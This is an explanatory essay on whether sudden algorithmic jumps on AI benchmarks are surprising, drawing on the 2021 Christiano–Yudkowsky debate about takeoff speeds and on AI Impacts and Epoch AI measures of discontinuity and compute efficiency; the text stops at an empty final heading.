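# Are sudden algorithmic jumps on a benchmark surprising when many researchers are making steady progress?

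## What counts as a jump, and what makes one surprising

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Records often rise in small steps, but now and then a single new method beats the old record by far more than anyone would have predicted from those steps. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued over how surprising such a jump is when many people have been making steady progress. The argument was prompted by EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Christiano said that giant jumps surprise him in a domain where a lot of people are trying and progress is steady, and that a valuable domain generally has a lot of people trying. Yudkowsky replied that the research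 leading to the most powerful systems might be in an area where few people had put in much effort, and that sudden gains remain possible there.

### Benchmarks, records and algorithms

From 2010, the organisers of ImageNet, a well-known benchmark, held a yearly competition in which programs labelled images. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study by the research group AI Impacts, reports that every team mislabelled at least 25 per cent of the images in both 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent, while all its rivals stayed above 25. The state of the art is the best result published to date, so this single entry lowered the record error rate by a third or more, even though most teams' error rates hardly changed that year.

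A benchmark score can improve because a team used more computing power or more data, not only because it found a better method. Algorithmic progress is only the improvement that comes from better methods when computing power and data are held fixed. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old result, a ratio that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the compute efficiency gain. If the new method needs a third of the computing power, the gain is 3, and a laboratory that uses as much computing power as before gets a result that would previously have needed three times as much. Published estimates seldom isolate the effect of the method so well. Epoch AI argues that much, and perhaps most, of what people call algorithmic progress in language models is really better training data.

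### One result, four sizes

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, the record was 95.0 per cent two years ago, 95.5 last year and 96.0 at the start of this year. Twelve months later, a new method scores 98.0. Each tenfold increase in computing power halves the old method's errors.

| Measure | Working | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 98 minus 96 | 2 points |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 40 wrong answers become 20 | half |
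| Factor saved in computing power | the old method needs ten times as much to halve its errors | 10 times |
| Years of past trend | 2 points, at half a point a year, is four years of progress in one | 3 years early |

The same result can be accurately described as a tenfold saving or as a two-point increase in the score.

Percentage points mislead because a point does not cost the same everywhere on the scale. Going from 50 per cent wrong to 49 is presumably much easier than halving an error rate of 2 per cent, as AI Impacts notes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this into a formula. They model a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a system's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

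score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. With α at 1, a rise from 49 to 51 per cent takes 0.08 units of capability, and a rise from 96 to 98 takes 0.71, about nine times as much. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent also takes 0.71, though it removes only about one error in fifty. Counting the share of errors removed therefore corrects for the flat top of the S-curve but not the flat bottom.

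The factor saved avoids much of this trouble, and in 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that it was the right unit for EfficientZero, where the scarce resource was frames of play. But the factor is infinite if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new score, because no amount of extra data will get it there. The factor also varies with the size of the experiment, so a single number may not describe an improvement. Epoch AI gives an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer saved a factor of 6.3 at a training budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations and a factor of 26 at a budget thirty times larger.

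Whether a jump of a given size is surprising also depends on how fast the field usually improves. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability in language models has fallen about sixfold a year (their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold). At that rate, a tenfold reduction is about fifteen months of ordinary progress, but in a field where the requirement had been falling 10 per cent a year, it would be more than two decades.

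The years-of-trend measure builds in that comparison. AI Impacts calls the result a discontinuity, meaning the number of years of progress, at the past rate, that arrived early. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase is a hundred years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything above ten years as substantial and anything above a hundred as large.

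The main weakness of this measure is that it depends on which scale we assume progress would have followed in a straight line. In the invented example, the new method is three years early if the line runs through the error rate, about five if it runs through the logarithm of the error rate, and nine if it runs through one divided by the error rate. AI Impacts puts AlexNet's jump at 3, 4 or 6 years on those three scales, all below the ten-year threshold. That threshold is also very high for a fast field. Where computing needs fall sixfold every year, a method would have to cut them about 60-million-fold to make ten years of progress in one step. When someone reports that machine learning has produced no ten-year discontinuity, it is therefore worth checking how large a jump would have qualified.

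### Surprise is a probability given beforehand

A jump is surprising to the extent that a person gave it a low probability beforehand. That probability depends on what the person knew as well as on the jump itself, so a modest jump can be more surprising than a large one.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that some method will halve the errors on a named benchmark within a year, and another gives 30 per cent. If it happens, the odds shift by three to one towards the second forecaster. If it doesn't, they shift by only nine to seven towards the first, so it takes between four and five quiet years to cancel one jump. A single jump is therefore evidence for the forecaster who expected more of them, but it falls far short of refuting the other. Christiano made roughly this complaint in 2021. He argued that one cannot win by citing isolated events to which he would have given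 10 per cent, because an opponent who gave jumps higher odds forecast worse in all the cases where nothing much happened.

How surprising a jump is also depends on who picked the example, and when. If each of a hundred benchmarks independently has a 1 per cent chance of a giant jump in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will jump. A reader who hears only about that one will overestimate how common jumps are. Any exact result is also improbable if described finely enough, so a jump has to be defined in advance, for example as halving the errors or saving a factor of five.

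How surprising a jump is also depends on how well established the earlier trend was. A new point far above a line fitted to two or three scattered points should not surprise anyone much, because the line's position was uncertain to begin with. AI Impacts has a researcher judge whether each discontinuity clearly departs from an established trend, and calls it "robust" only if it does. ImageNet had two years of results before AlexNet, and the group considered the shape of that trend entirely ambiguous. Christiano's claim is about domains with steady progress, and a domain needs some history before anyone can call its progress steady.

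### Rare, unimportant or slow

People who play down jumps may be claiming that jumps are rare, that they add little to total progress, or that progress is slow. None of these follows from the others.

Rare jumps can account for a substantial share of progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) examined trends chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps. In those trends, large and robust discontinuities made up 1.4 per cent of new data points but 14 per cent of all progress. Someone who predicts no jump at the next data point will nearly always be right, but may still misjudge how much of a field's progress came from jumps.

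The share of progress that comes from jumps depends on the scale. Suppose a quantity doubles ten times, from 1 to 1,024. In plain units, the last doubling accounts for about half of the total gain, so it would look like a giant leap even though it was exactly like the nine before it. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally, it accounts for a tenth. A logarithmic scale is fairer for anything that grows by multiplication, and claims about the share due to jumps mean little without a stated scale.

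Progress can be fast without being a jump or a surprise. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best language models rose by about 0.55 units a year, close to a straight line. That yearly gain is roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. This is fast by most standards, but a forecaster could have predicted it by extending the line. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to its neighbours. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without a sudden jump.

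Growth like this can still feel sudden to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the same blog, describes a thought experiment in which a machine's IQ starts at a tenth of a point and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal prints a paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the growth rate is the same. An observer would report a jump if they saw only the change in society, but not if they had a graph showing the constant growth rate.

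Progress can also be slow and come in lumps. If a record stands still for a century and a new invention then delivers all the progress expected from the old trend over that century, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity, because nothing arrived early. Anyone who had watched the record stand still for ninety-nine years would probably be surprised anyway.

### A break in level and a break in slope

So far a jump has meant a break in level, where the record steps up and may then continue at its old pace. A field can also have a break in slope, where the record starts to climb faster without stepping up, so the change isn't visible on the day it happens. If a step puts a field one year ahead of its old trend and the pace then returns to normal, the field is still one year ahead a decade later. If there is no step but the pace doubles, the field is one year ahead after one year and ten years ahead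 after ten.

Progress can jump and accelerate at the same time, or accelerate without a jump. In AI Impacts' data, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend in 1956, and much faster growth began then. Land speed records began rising about ninety times faster around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but no record was ten or more years ahead of the trend through all records. A rule for finding jumps has to specify when a faster pace counts as the new trend. AI Impacts generally counts it from the third point onwards, so a lasting acceleration produces at most a couple of discontinuities before it becomes the expected rate.

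Language models may have had a break in slope recently. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of the best models. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The evidence is suggestive at most. The ratio, 1.95, fell just short of their threshold of a doubling, and when they ran the same test on simulated records with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. If the bend is real, three years at the new pace would put the frontier about one unit above the old line, or nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate, without any single model having to stand out.

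A single invention can also spread its effect over many years. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing power used in training, which rose every year, so one design change could produce what looked like steady yearly progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency owes more to this regular growth in computing power than to a stream of new ideas. If so, a smooth record is weak evidence that the ideas behind it were small. However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, while the efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold is a long extrapolation from them to 10^23.

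## The case that crowded fields improve in small steps

Christiano claims that when many people are making slow, steady progress in a field, giant jumps are surprising, and he doesn't expect them to account for most of the progress. He also claims that a domain worth a lot of money will generally have many people working on it. If he is right on both points, records in the most valuable fields should mostly rise in small steps.

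He offered both as descriptions of what typically happens, not as laws. In a comment on the November discussion, he gave about a 30 per cent chance that the world economy will one day double within a year without having first doubled within four years. He gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the wilder future Yudkowsky imagines. He also said that a large jump on a benchmark becomes less likely as more people work on it and aim at it more directly, but that the probability never reaches zero.

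The condition about slow, steady progress leaves out more than the fields that are too new to have a trend. A field whose record has always lurched falls outside the claim, and so does a benchmark that nobody has tried hard to beat, even if it belongs to a famous field. (Critics objected that the answer then depends on where one draws the field's boundary.)

Christiano also put a condition on the half about money when he restated it, saying that many people will work on a goal if it is obviously very valuable. He accepted that people may not see that a domain is about to become profitable, but he thought this was hard to miss when the stakes were high, because high stakes attract speculative investment. He had admitted an exception in September, in an online discussion with Yudkowsky of his essay on how fast AI will take off (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He had wrongly expected Google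 to compete harder with the chipmaker Nvidia, which he believed was selling its processors at a tenfold markup. He also counted AI laboratories' failures to invest in larger models as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, although he thought the evidence against it was stronger.

### Easy gains go first

People who work on a problem usually try the easy and promising improvements early, so the ones that remain take more effort. In the September discussion, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that doesn't work until somebody tells its builders about one missing trick. His example was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network so that the network trains more easily. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it at the state of the art, because the teams there have already made the easy improvements. If a struggling team finds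 the trick and its score goes from 20 to 80 per cent, the record rises by only one point if a rival already has 79.

The same reasoning predicts jumps where people have spent little. Christiano's example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He said that an individual programmer had set the previous record, and that progress leaps when a large laboratory takes over. Even so, he estimated that the jump equaled only a few years of progress. He guessed that any reasonable curve relating playing strength to research spending would have roughly predicted it, though he admitted he didn't know the history in much detail.

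If he is right about Go, a field needs both a large workforce and gradual growth in spending to avoid jumps. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people had spent $100 billion on research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

However, a large improvement that is hard to find will still be there after people have found all the easy ones. The low-hanging-fruit argument therefore implies that each further gain takes more work, not that each gain is smaller. It supports the case for small steps only if large improvements also tend to be made a piece at a time, which Christiano argued for separately.

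### New methods usually start out worse

Christiano accepted that a new kind of technology often replaces an old one and then improves faster, but he disputed that the replacement usually produces a jump. He thought a new method is usually worse than the old one when it first appears, and people have to work on it for some time before it catches up. In a small field, nobody may notice the new method until it is ahead. In a big field, people usually notice well before that and invest a significant fraction of what the old method receives. An observer can then plot the progress of both methods and estimate when the curves will cross. He thought this was true of solar power, digital computers, deep learning and early cars, though he said he didn't know much about the history of cars.

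Suppose an old method scores 100 and improves by 10 per cent a year, while a new one scores 50 and improves by 30 per cent a year.

| Year | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 146 | 143 |
| 5 | 161 | 186 |
| 10 | 259 | 689 |

If researchers test both methods every year, the record goes from 146 to 186 in the fifth year. That is about a year and a half ahead of the old trend, and anyone who had plotted the new method from the start would have expected it. The record then grows by 30 per cent a year, so the crossing shows up mainly as a change in slope. But if people develop the new method for another purpose and nobody tries it on this benchmark until the tenth year, the record jumps to 689. That is just over ten years ahead of trend, enough for AI Impacts to call it a substantial discontinuity.

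The two methods improve at the same rates in both versions, and the only difference is how early somebody tested the method that started out worse. The crossing-curves argument therefore depends on the half of the claim that concerns money, because the prospect of profit is supposed to make people test a method while it is still worse.

One critic replied that a poor start makes a sudden change more likely, because people invest little in a method while it is behind, which leaves a lot of room for rapid improvement once they switch. This objection is fair if investors switch late and all at once. Christiano answered that in big fields they start to switch well before the method overtakes its rivals. Who is right depends on how investors behave, and neither offered data on that.

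Christiano also made an exception for technologies with such a large fixed cost that nobody can build a cheap, poor version first, so the earliest one that works at all is already much better than what came before. He thought such cases were rare. He also granted that people could make excellent arguments in advance for treating nuclear weapons as a special case, but said nobody had yet done the same for AI.

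His most relevant example was the Transformer. In hindsight it seems like a decisive invention, but he thought it hardly showed on a graph of translation quality over time. He had only one good graph in mind, and he described his answer as partly a prediction of what other graphs would show. Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed the same question in September, when Christiano said that people had adopted the Transformer before they began testing models on the tasks where it helps most.

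### Small teams in large fields

Christiano's remaining argument is that as a field grows, surprises from a group of a given size should become smaller relative to the field's total work. A small group working out of sight can accumulate a certain amount of progress before anyone else hears of it. He mentioned 20 person-years as an example, which is half a year of everybody's work in a field of 40 people but less than two days' worth in a field of 4,000.

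He thought that by 2021 most apparent surprises came from big private projects whose results were not made public for a while. Their progress looked gradual to insiders but like a jump to everyone else when it was announced. He expected even these jumps to become less common. He also thought the usefulness of AI products would rise smoothly, except for jumps that depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release them.

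The comparison of person-years assumes that a year of work produces roughly the same amount of progress on any team. This assumption fails for a small team with a much better idea, so the argument should do little to persuade someone who expects such teams. It is more convincing about ordinary surprises, where a group has just worked hard in private.

Christiano thought machine learning was not yet improving in tiny steps. In 2021, he considered it normal for a few people at Google to halve training time after thinking about network design for a while. He expected such steps to shrink eventually, but not by 2024.

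### A generalisation from experience

Even if all these arguments are right, one could still expect a jump when an important idea has no weak early version, or when its inventors keep it to themselves until it far outperforms existing methods.

Smooth progress may also cause crowding. A critic pointed out that many people will join a field if it offers many small improvements that are profitable and don't require exceptional talent. If it offers only a few large improvements, few people will be able to contribute. Crowding would then be a sign that progress is already smooth, not the reason for it. It would still be a useful sign, but it would be little evidence of whether a large improvement lies further ahead, and adding researchers would not by itself make the steps smaller.

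A field that has moved in small steps for years evidently contains many small improvements, so its steady progress is also a reason to expect more of them, whether ten people work in it or ten thousand. Christiano described a similar method of his own, in which he extrapolates from how well things work now and how fast they are improving.

The claim, then, is best read as an empirical generalisation, and some mechanisms would help explain it if it is true. When critics pressed him, Christiano appealed to the historical record. He said that the argument for a sudden breakthrough in AI would apply equally to solar panels, rockets or semiconductors, so if it were sound, much of the past progress in those fields should have been abrupt. He also said that new methods overtake old ones all the time while progress stays smooth, and that anyone who expects overtaking to cause jumps would have to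 explain this.

### A tenth of progress from jumps

Christiano guessed that for algorithms on problems people care about, big jumps supply about 10 per cent of log-scale progress and relatively smooth improvements supply the other 90. If an algorithm had become a million times faster, jumps would account for a factor of about 4 and smooth improvements for a factor of about 250,000. He was answering a commenter's question about algorithms, which seem a natural place to look for leaps because a new one can change how fast the running time grows with the size of the problem. He was thinking of fields such as graph algorithms and combinatorial optimisation (finding the best arrangement among a vast number of possibilities), and he warned that his knowledge of them wasn't deep. In another comment he said it was not at all plausible that more than 30 per cent of progress comes from unexpected newcomers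 that jump over the competition.

He listed some exceptions. Large jumps can happen on very niche problems, as one would expect if few people work on them. Sometimes an old algorithm works well in practice but is slow in the worst case, and a new one is fast in every case. That is a large improvement in theory, but people who use the algorithm may notice little change.

Thresholds can also produce jumps. For many hard problems, researchers settle for an algorithm that guarantees some fraction of the best possible result. In Christiano's example, the old algorithm guarantees 0.87 and the new one 0.92. The higher guarantee doesn't matter to a user who needs only 0.85. But a user who needs 0.9 can't rely on the old algorithm and would have to use something far slower, so the new one is an enormous improvement for that user.

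The estimate is hard to test in this form. Christiano let the size of a "smooth" step depend on how many people work on the problem, but he didn't specify that size. He also said that jumps account for a smaller share of progress under a stricter standard for which problems people care about, but he didn't set the standard. The answer also depends on when the count begins, because he thought researchers usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and make slow progress after that.

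Sorting shows how much the starting point can matter. To sort a million items, insertion sort takes roughly a trillion steps (a million squared), while merge sort takes about 20 million, which is 50,000 times fewer. If the move from one to the other counts as progress, it dwarfs most later improvements. But the commenter who raised the example noted that John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort in 1945, the same year Konrad Zuse wrote down an insertion sort, so merge sort did not follow a long record of slower sorting. The commenter eventually conceded that performance usually improves more smoothly than ideas do, except perhaps in that quick early phase.

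Recent evidence on language models gives a different picture when progress is broken down by innovation instead of by date. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises experiments comparing the Transformer with the older LSTM. Most of the innovations tested gave small savings in computing power that stayed the same at every scale. Together they reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten, which the researchers put at under 10 per cent of the total improvement they extrapolate to 2025. The share could be as high as 23 per cent on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of ten is nearly a quarter of the estimated 20,000-fold total. Either way, most of the gain came from innovations whose advantage grows with the amount of computing power. Epoch AI thinks a small handful of changes may be responsible, but warns that relaxing some of the assumptions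 behind estimates of software progress could shift those estimates by close to a factor of ten.

This is consistent with Christiano's figure, which concerns jumps in performance over time, because savings of this kind arrive gradually. But if a few ideas produced most of the gain, the smoothness didn't come from many researchers each adding a little.

### The mainstream assumption

To apply the claim to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world economy, Christiano needs a further premise. Yudkowsky asked him whether his view depended on the decisive research being in the mainstream, rather than in an odd corner of the field whose methods had, a few months earlier, been less profitable than the alternatives for everything they could do. Christiano agreed that it definitely depended on something like that.

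He used "mainstream" to describe how much work was going into the research. He expected the research that leads to transformative AI to have more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021, but it didn't have to be the most profitable way of doing anything yet. A method that needed four times as much data as the best one on tasks people care about would already excite a lot of investors.

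He ranked some fields by how competitive they were. From least to most competitive, they were learning Atari games from very little play (which is what EfficientZero did), language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more competitive than any of these. He estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. In the September discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and guessed that it would eventually reach trillions.

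He expected so much investment because of the same crossing-curves argument. He thought that the line of work leading to the most powerful systems would be mediocre before it was great, and that even the mediocre version would be extremely valuable for speeding up research, especially AI research. Investors would therefore have years to notice it. Another participant who shared this view expected at least three years' warning. Yudkowsky answered that a large field can contain areas where few people work, and that technologies often emerge from one of them.

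If, by this ranking, Atari games are too neglected for a jump there to count much against Christiano, then smooth progress on other neglected benchmarks can't count much in his favour. Yudkowsky pointed this out, noting that most of the records on a graph he had posted earlier, which seemed to support Christiano, also came from tasks that weren't very profitable. Christiano replied that most things people work hard on do improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance than argue over past cases. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify counting evidence from small benchmarks for only one side.

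### What would count against the claim

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what could seriously challenge his view before transformative AI was obviously close. Christiano answered that a big application of AI would, if somebody achieved it through a clever insight in a domain that wasn't crowded. At other times he gave further examples, mostly about a project's financial return relative to its cost.

| Event | Christiano's stated reaction |
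|---|---|
| A project returns much less than it cost | No surprise |
| A project returns ten times its cost, in a case that someone picked because it worked | No surprise |
| People spend $1 billion a year on a technology, and its profits go from nothing to $1 billion a year | Not much surprise |
| The Atari method turns out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work | Real surprise |
| Someone spends $1 billion and then earns $100 billion a year | The kind of story that he finds crazy |

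The robot example involves the same algorithm that started the argument. Christiano was fairly relaxed about a large gain on a little-studied Atari benchmark. He would have been surprised if the same gain had mattered in robotics, where much larger teams were working in laboratories with more than $100 million in funding. He said something unexpected could still beat those teams, but that he would bet against it every time.

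He wanted anyone who cited a counterexample to say how big the application was and how crowded the domain. If the domain was anywhere near as competitive as he expected transformative AI to be, he would regard his view as falsified. If it was a few orders of magnitude less competitive, even one example would seriously challenge his view. He gave no exact thresholds, and his remarks on machine translation show how much they matter. He didn't expect an unknown newcomer to beat Google at cheap translation between widely used languages. Yet he found it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate, and he said he would need to study the economics to know how surprised to be if they did.

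Measuring importance by revenue also makes it harder to test Christiano's view against Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and slow adoption would keep many technical breakthroughs from earning much, so neither of them expected $100 billion products to appear suddenly. Christiano recognised that this removed many of the easiest tests, because revenue had been his only general measure of whether people cared about a result.

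## The case that neglected frontiers allow sudden gains

Yudkowsky accepts that an industry with many competitors can improve steadily, as small innovations add up to slightly better performance every year. He doubts that the most powerful AI will come from an industry like that. In November 2021, he said it wouldn't surprise him if few people had put much effort into the decisive line of work since a prototype two years earlier. That would make it a neglected frontier. Christiano's claim allows large jumps in neglected areas, so much of the dispute is about whether something very valuable can stay neglected until shortly before it works.

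### How a valuable line of work stays neglected

Yudkowsky's example was machine translation, which has an obvious use and which Google has long worked on. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on it, and that most of them were applying existing techniques to another language, or making a small change to beat the record by 1.2 per cent and publish a paper, rather than looking for new ideas. If only one in ten was looking for new ideas, 270 people were producing steady gains and 30 might find a large one.

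He thought the language model GPT-3 seemed to understand text well enough that it should be able to translate very well, if somebody worked out how to use that knowledge. He added that people can overlook an opportunity like this for an arbitrarily long time.

Translation also shows that something can be valuable without attracting much money. Yudkowsky expected much better translation to be hugely valuable to the economy but not very profitable, because competitors would drive the price down or Google would give it away. Christiano roughly guessed that in 2024 the whole area would earn tens of millions of dollars a year. Expected revenue of that size would fund only a modest number of researchers, however much users gained. Christiano could consistently reply that his claim is about domains that are worth a lot of money to their investors, but the claim then leaves out anything whose benefits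 go mostly to other people.

A field can also neglect a good idea even if everyone acts reasonably. One commenter on the November discussion pointed out that a researcher may have good reasons for optimism, based on specialised experience that she can't quickly pass on to investors or colleagues. They would be right not to fund every enthusiast, so her line of work stays small until she has a result to show them.

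Investors may commit money all at once when the result comes. In his September discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that a slightly worse system may well exist beforehand but may not persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling up. Christiano had already accepted that progress can jump when spending does, so he should find this argument fairly easy to accept, except that he expects investors to move earlier.

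Christiano had a good reply to the translation example. If a new idea could suddenly beat Google's work on AI in general by a wide margin, then a new idea should also have a fair chance of doing the same in translation. He asked why Yudkowsky would put about 50 per cent on the first and less than 10 per cent on the second, and why people wouldn't go on overlooking the opportunity in AI too, leaving Google to make slow, boring progress. Yudkowsky didn't answer directly. The challenge matters because neglect explains why a large improvement might still be available, but not why anyone would find it soon or why it would work so well at once.

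Yudkowsky came closer to an answer when the conversation turned to human evolution. He described general intelligence as a product that brains make, and said that an animal needs a great deal of it before it beats specialised competitors. Even a thousand years ago, humans couldn't travel as fast as cheetahs. An investor who wanted speed would have paid for better muscles and tendons, and would have had no reason to fund human brains until very late. Yudkowsky thought investors might likewise pay for better factory robots while the research that leads to general AI gets little money.

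Christiano replied that the comparison leaves out the use of AI he cares about most, speeding up research. He expected AI to do this years before any system could take over the world. Natural selection had no way to use early human brains to breed faster cheetahs, but a company can use an early AI to design the next one. The analogy shows that a capability can grow for a long time without improving a particular measure, such as running speed, but not that the capability would be useless for everything investors care about.

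### From impossible to expensive

Yudkowsky thought a sudden gain could start without a large improvement on any benchmark. In a story he had been drafting about how a catastrophe might begin, Google researchers publish a technique that trains very large networks about ten times faster. He added that the tenfold figure was neither essential to the story nor particularly likely. He thought the decisive innovation would more probably make it possible, with a lot of computing power, to do one step of the problem that nobody could realistically do before.

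In his revised story, the published technique looks like a 20 per cent improvement. Another team then adapts it so that its AI can keep learning from experience while it runs, which had never worked well enough before. Progress on the original benchmark would look ordinary that year, but the second team's success would follow a series of failures that gave no trend to extrapolate.

A system with several parts can behave like this even if only one part improves. Suppose a task takes ten steps, nine of which succeed 99 per cent of the time and one of which succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. The system completes the task about once in 1,100 attempts. If a new idea raises the weak step to 90 per cent, the system completes the task 82 per cent of the time. The jump would be much less surprising to someone who knew which step was holding the system back and had measured its gradual improvement.

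Yudkowsky's historical example was a method from the early days of deep learning, which used simple networks called restricted Boltzmann machines to build deeper ones that researchers could train. He thought the method probably wouldn't show up on a graph of performance, but that it got people asking what makes a deep network trainable, which led to later advances. Christiano doubted that it had mattered much historically. Yudkowsky admitted that he had watched these events from a distance and hadn't read a detailed history, so the example is weak evidence.

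Christiano also thought that a forecaster needn't decide whether a change is fundamentally new or boring, because he would extrapolate from current progress either way. Extrapolation is sensible for something that already works a little, but it gives no guidance on when something that has never worked will start working.

Holden Karnofsky, another participant, wanted to know how big a jump Yudkowsky had in mind. He asked whether a gain of less than tenfold in something important would lead fairly directly to upheaval, or whether the real gain would be about a hundredfold and only look small at first because people were measuring something else. Yudkowsky compared the jump to adding a gear that makes a machine start to run, rather than turning up a dial so that everything goes 50 per cent faster.

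The neglected frontier could be a handful of people inside a rich laboratory, so this argument does not require a tiny organization to overtake the largest ones. Karnofsky asked whether people with $1 million to $10 million a year might overtake several laboratories that each spend over $1 billion. Yudkowsky said his view still allowed it, but it was probably no longer what he mainly expected, because many of the interesting recent results had come from people who spent heavily on computing power. If the decisive step came from a small group inside such a laboratory, an outsider could learn little from the field's total budget about how much work had gone into it.

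### Nearly complete predecessors

Christiano argued in his essay on AI takeoff that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and would already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepted that a predecessor always exists, but objected to the assumption that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights has 95 per cent of the ability of a system with all 20, or even 10 per cent of its effect.

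He offered Christiano several examples:

- The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower.
- AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology, but it broke the trend in Go performance.
- DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them.
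- Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Yudkowsky also used the arithmetic of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, it grows to about 22,000 times its starting size. The two averages differ by 0.2 per cent. He thought AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold.

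These examples show that a small difference in technology can make a large difference in results. They are weaker evidence of jumps in a measure that many people were already working to improve. Bitcoin, for instance, had no established record for cryptocurrency transactions to beat. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are more relevant, since people had measured progress at both tasks for years, but Christiano thought few people had spent much on Go before DeepMind arrived. Yudkowsky was also answering a request for good examples, so his list doesn't show how common such cases are.

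Christiano answered that most valuable things need many pieces. The more people have searched an area, he said, the more confident we can be that doing much better will take a lot more work. He thought this held extremely reliably in industries as big as machine learning or semiconductors, where a small idea rarely has a big impact without a lot of effort. Yudkowsky understood him to mean that a secret could exist only where the industry was tiny and the invention had almost no direct value.

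### Where a field begins and ends

One commenter objected that Christiano's predictions depend on where he draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers came along, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. How crowded their field was therefore depends on how it is defined. Similarly, when a startup beats a large company, someone can always say that nobody else was working on that exact problem.

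The commenter then imagined that a small group invents something, which he called Technology X, and transformative AI suddenly arrives as a result. A defender of Christiano could say afterwards that AI was a crowded field but Technology X wasn't, so nothing unexpected had happened. If this defence is always available, no result could disprove the claim, so it doesn't predict anything. It needs a rule for deciding what counts as a field, which people can apply before they know which technique will win.

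A second commenter replied that the choice of boundary matters less than it seems, because progress should be jumpier in narrower fields. If a field has a hundred equally important subfields and one improves tenfold in a year while the others stand still, the field as a whole improves by only 2.3 per cent when averaged on a logarithmic scale. Similarly, a startup's growth can look explosive and still be small relative to the world economy. The commenter noted that a very successful startup can become a billion-dollar company within a few years, but that by 2021 none had reached a trillion dollars in less than a decade.

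The objector welcomed this answer but asked how to weight the subfields. On some measures, the Manhattan Project was a small jump in military technology as a whole, yet nuclear weapons mattered far more than most other kinds of weapon. If the subfield that improved tenfold accounts for half the field's importance instead of a hundredth, the whole field improves by a factor of 3.2. Averaging therefore smooths out jumps only when no single subfield accounts for such a large share.

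Christiano's reply comes closer to the rule the objector wanted. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art on a task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He thought this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. On this reading, the forecaster names the task first and counts everyone trying to get better at it by any method, however few work on the winning technique. The arrival of Technology X would therefore count against Christiano.

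This rule removes most of the objection, but someone still has to decide in advance which tasks people care about and how many researchers count as a crowd. Otherwise the defender can still say after a jump that nobody had really cared about the task. Yudkowsky made roughly this complaint about EfficientZero, the Atari program that had started the argument.

In another reply, a commenter said it was misleading to look only at successful startups. If startups as a group earned 100 per cent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5, something would be badly wrong with Christiano's picture, but a return of 10 per cent would look like ordinary compensation for risk. The objector answered, correctly, that a smooth average return doesn't imply smooth progress. If a hundred startups cost $1 million each, one returns $110 million and the others return nothing, the investors earn 10 per cent overall,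 but the successful company may still have transformed its field suddenly.

The same defender of Christiano added that small teams do well in some industries and badly in others. A handful of people can make a video game that earns tens of millions of dollars, while a self-driving car company usually has to raise billions first. He thought the first transformative AI might well resemble a surprise hit by a small games studio, but pointed out that a lot of the economy doesn't work that way.

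### New ideas that change the slope

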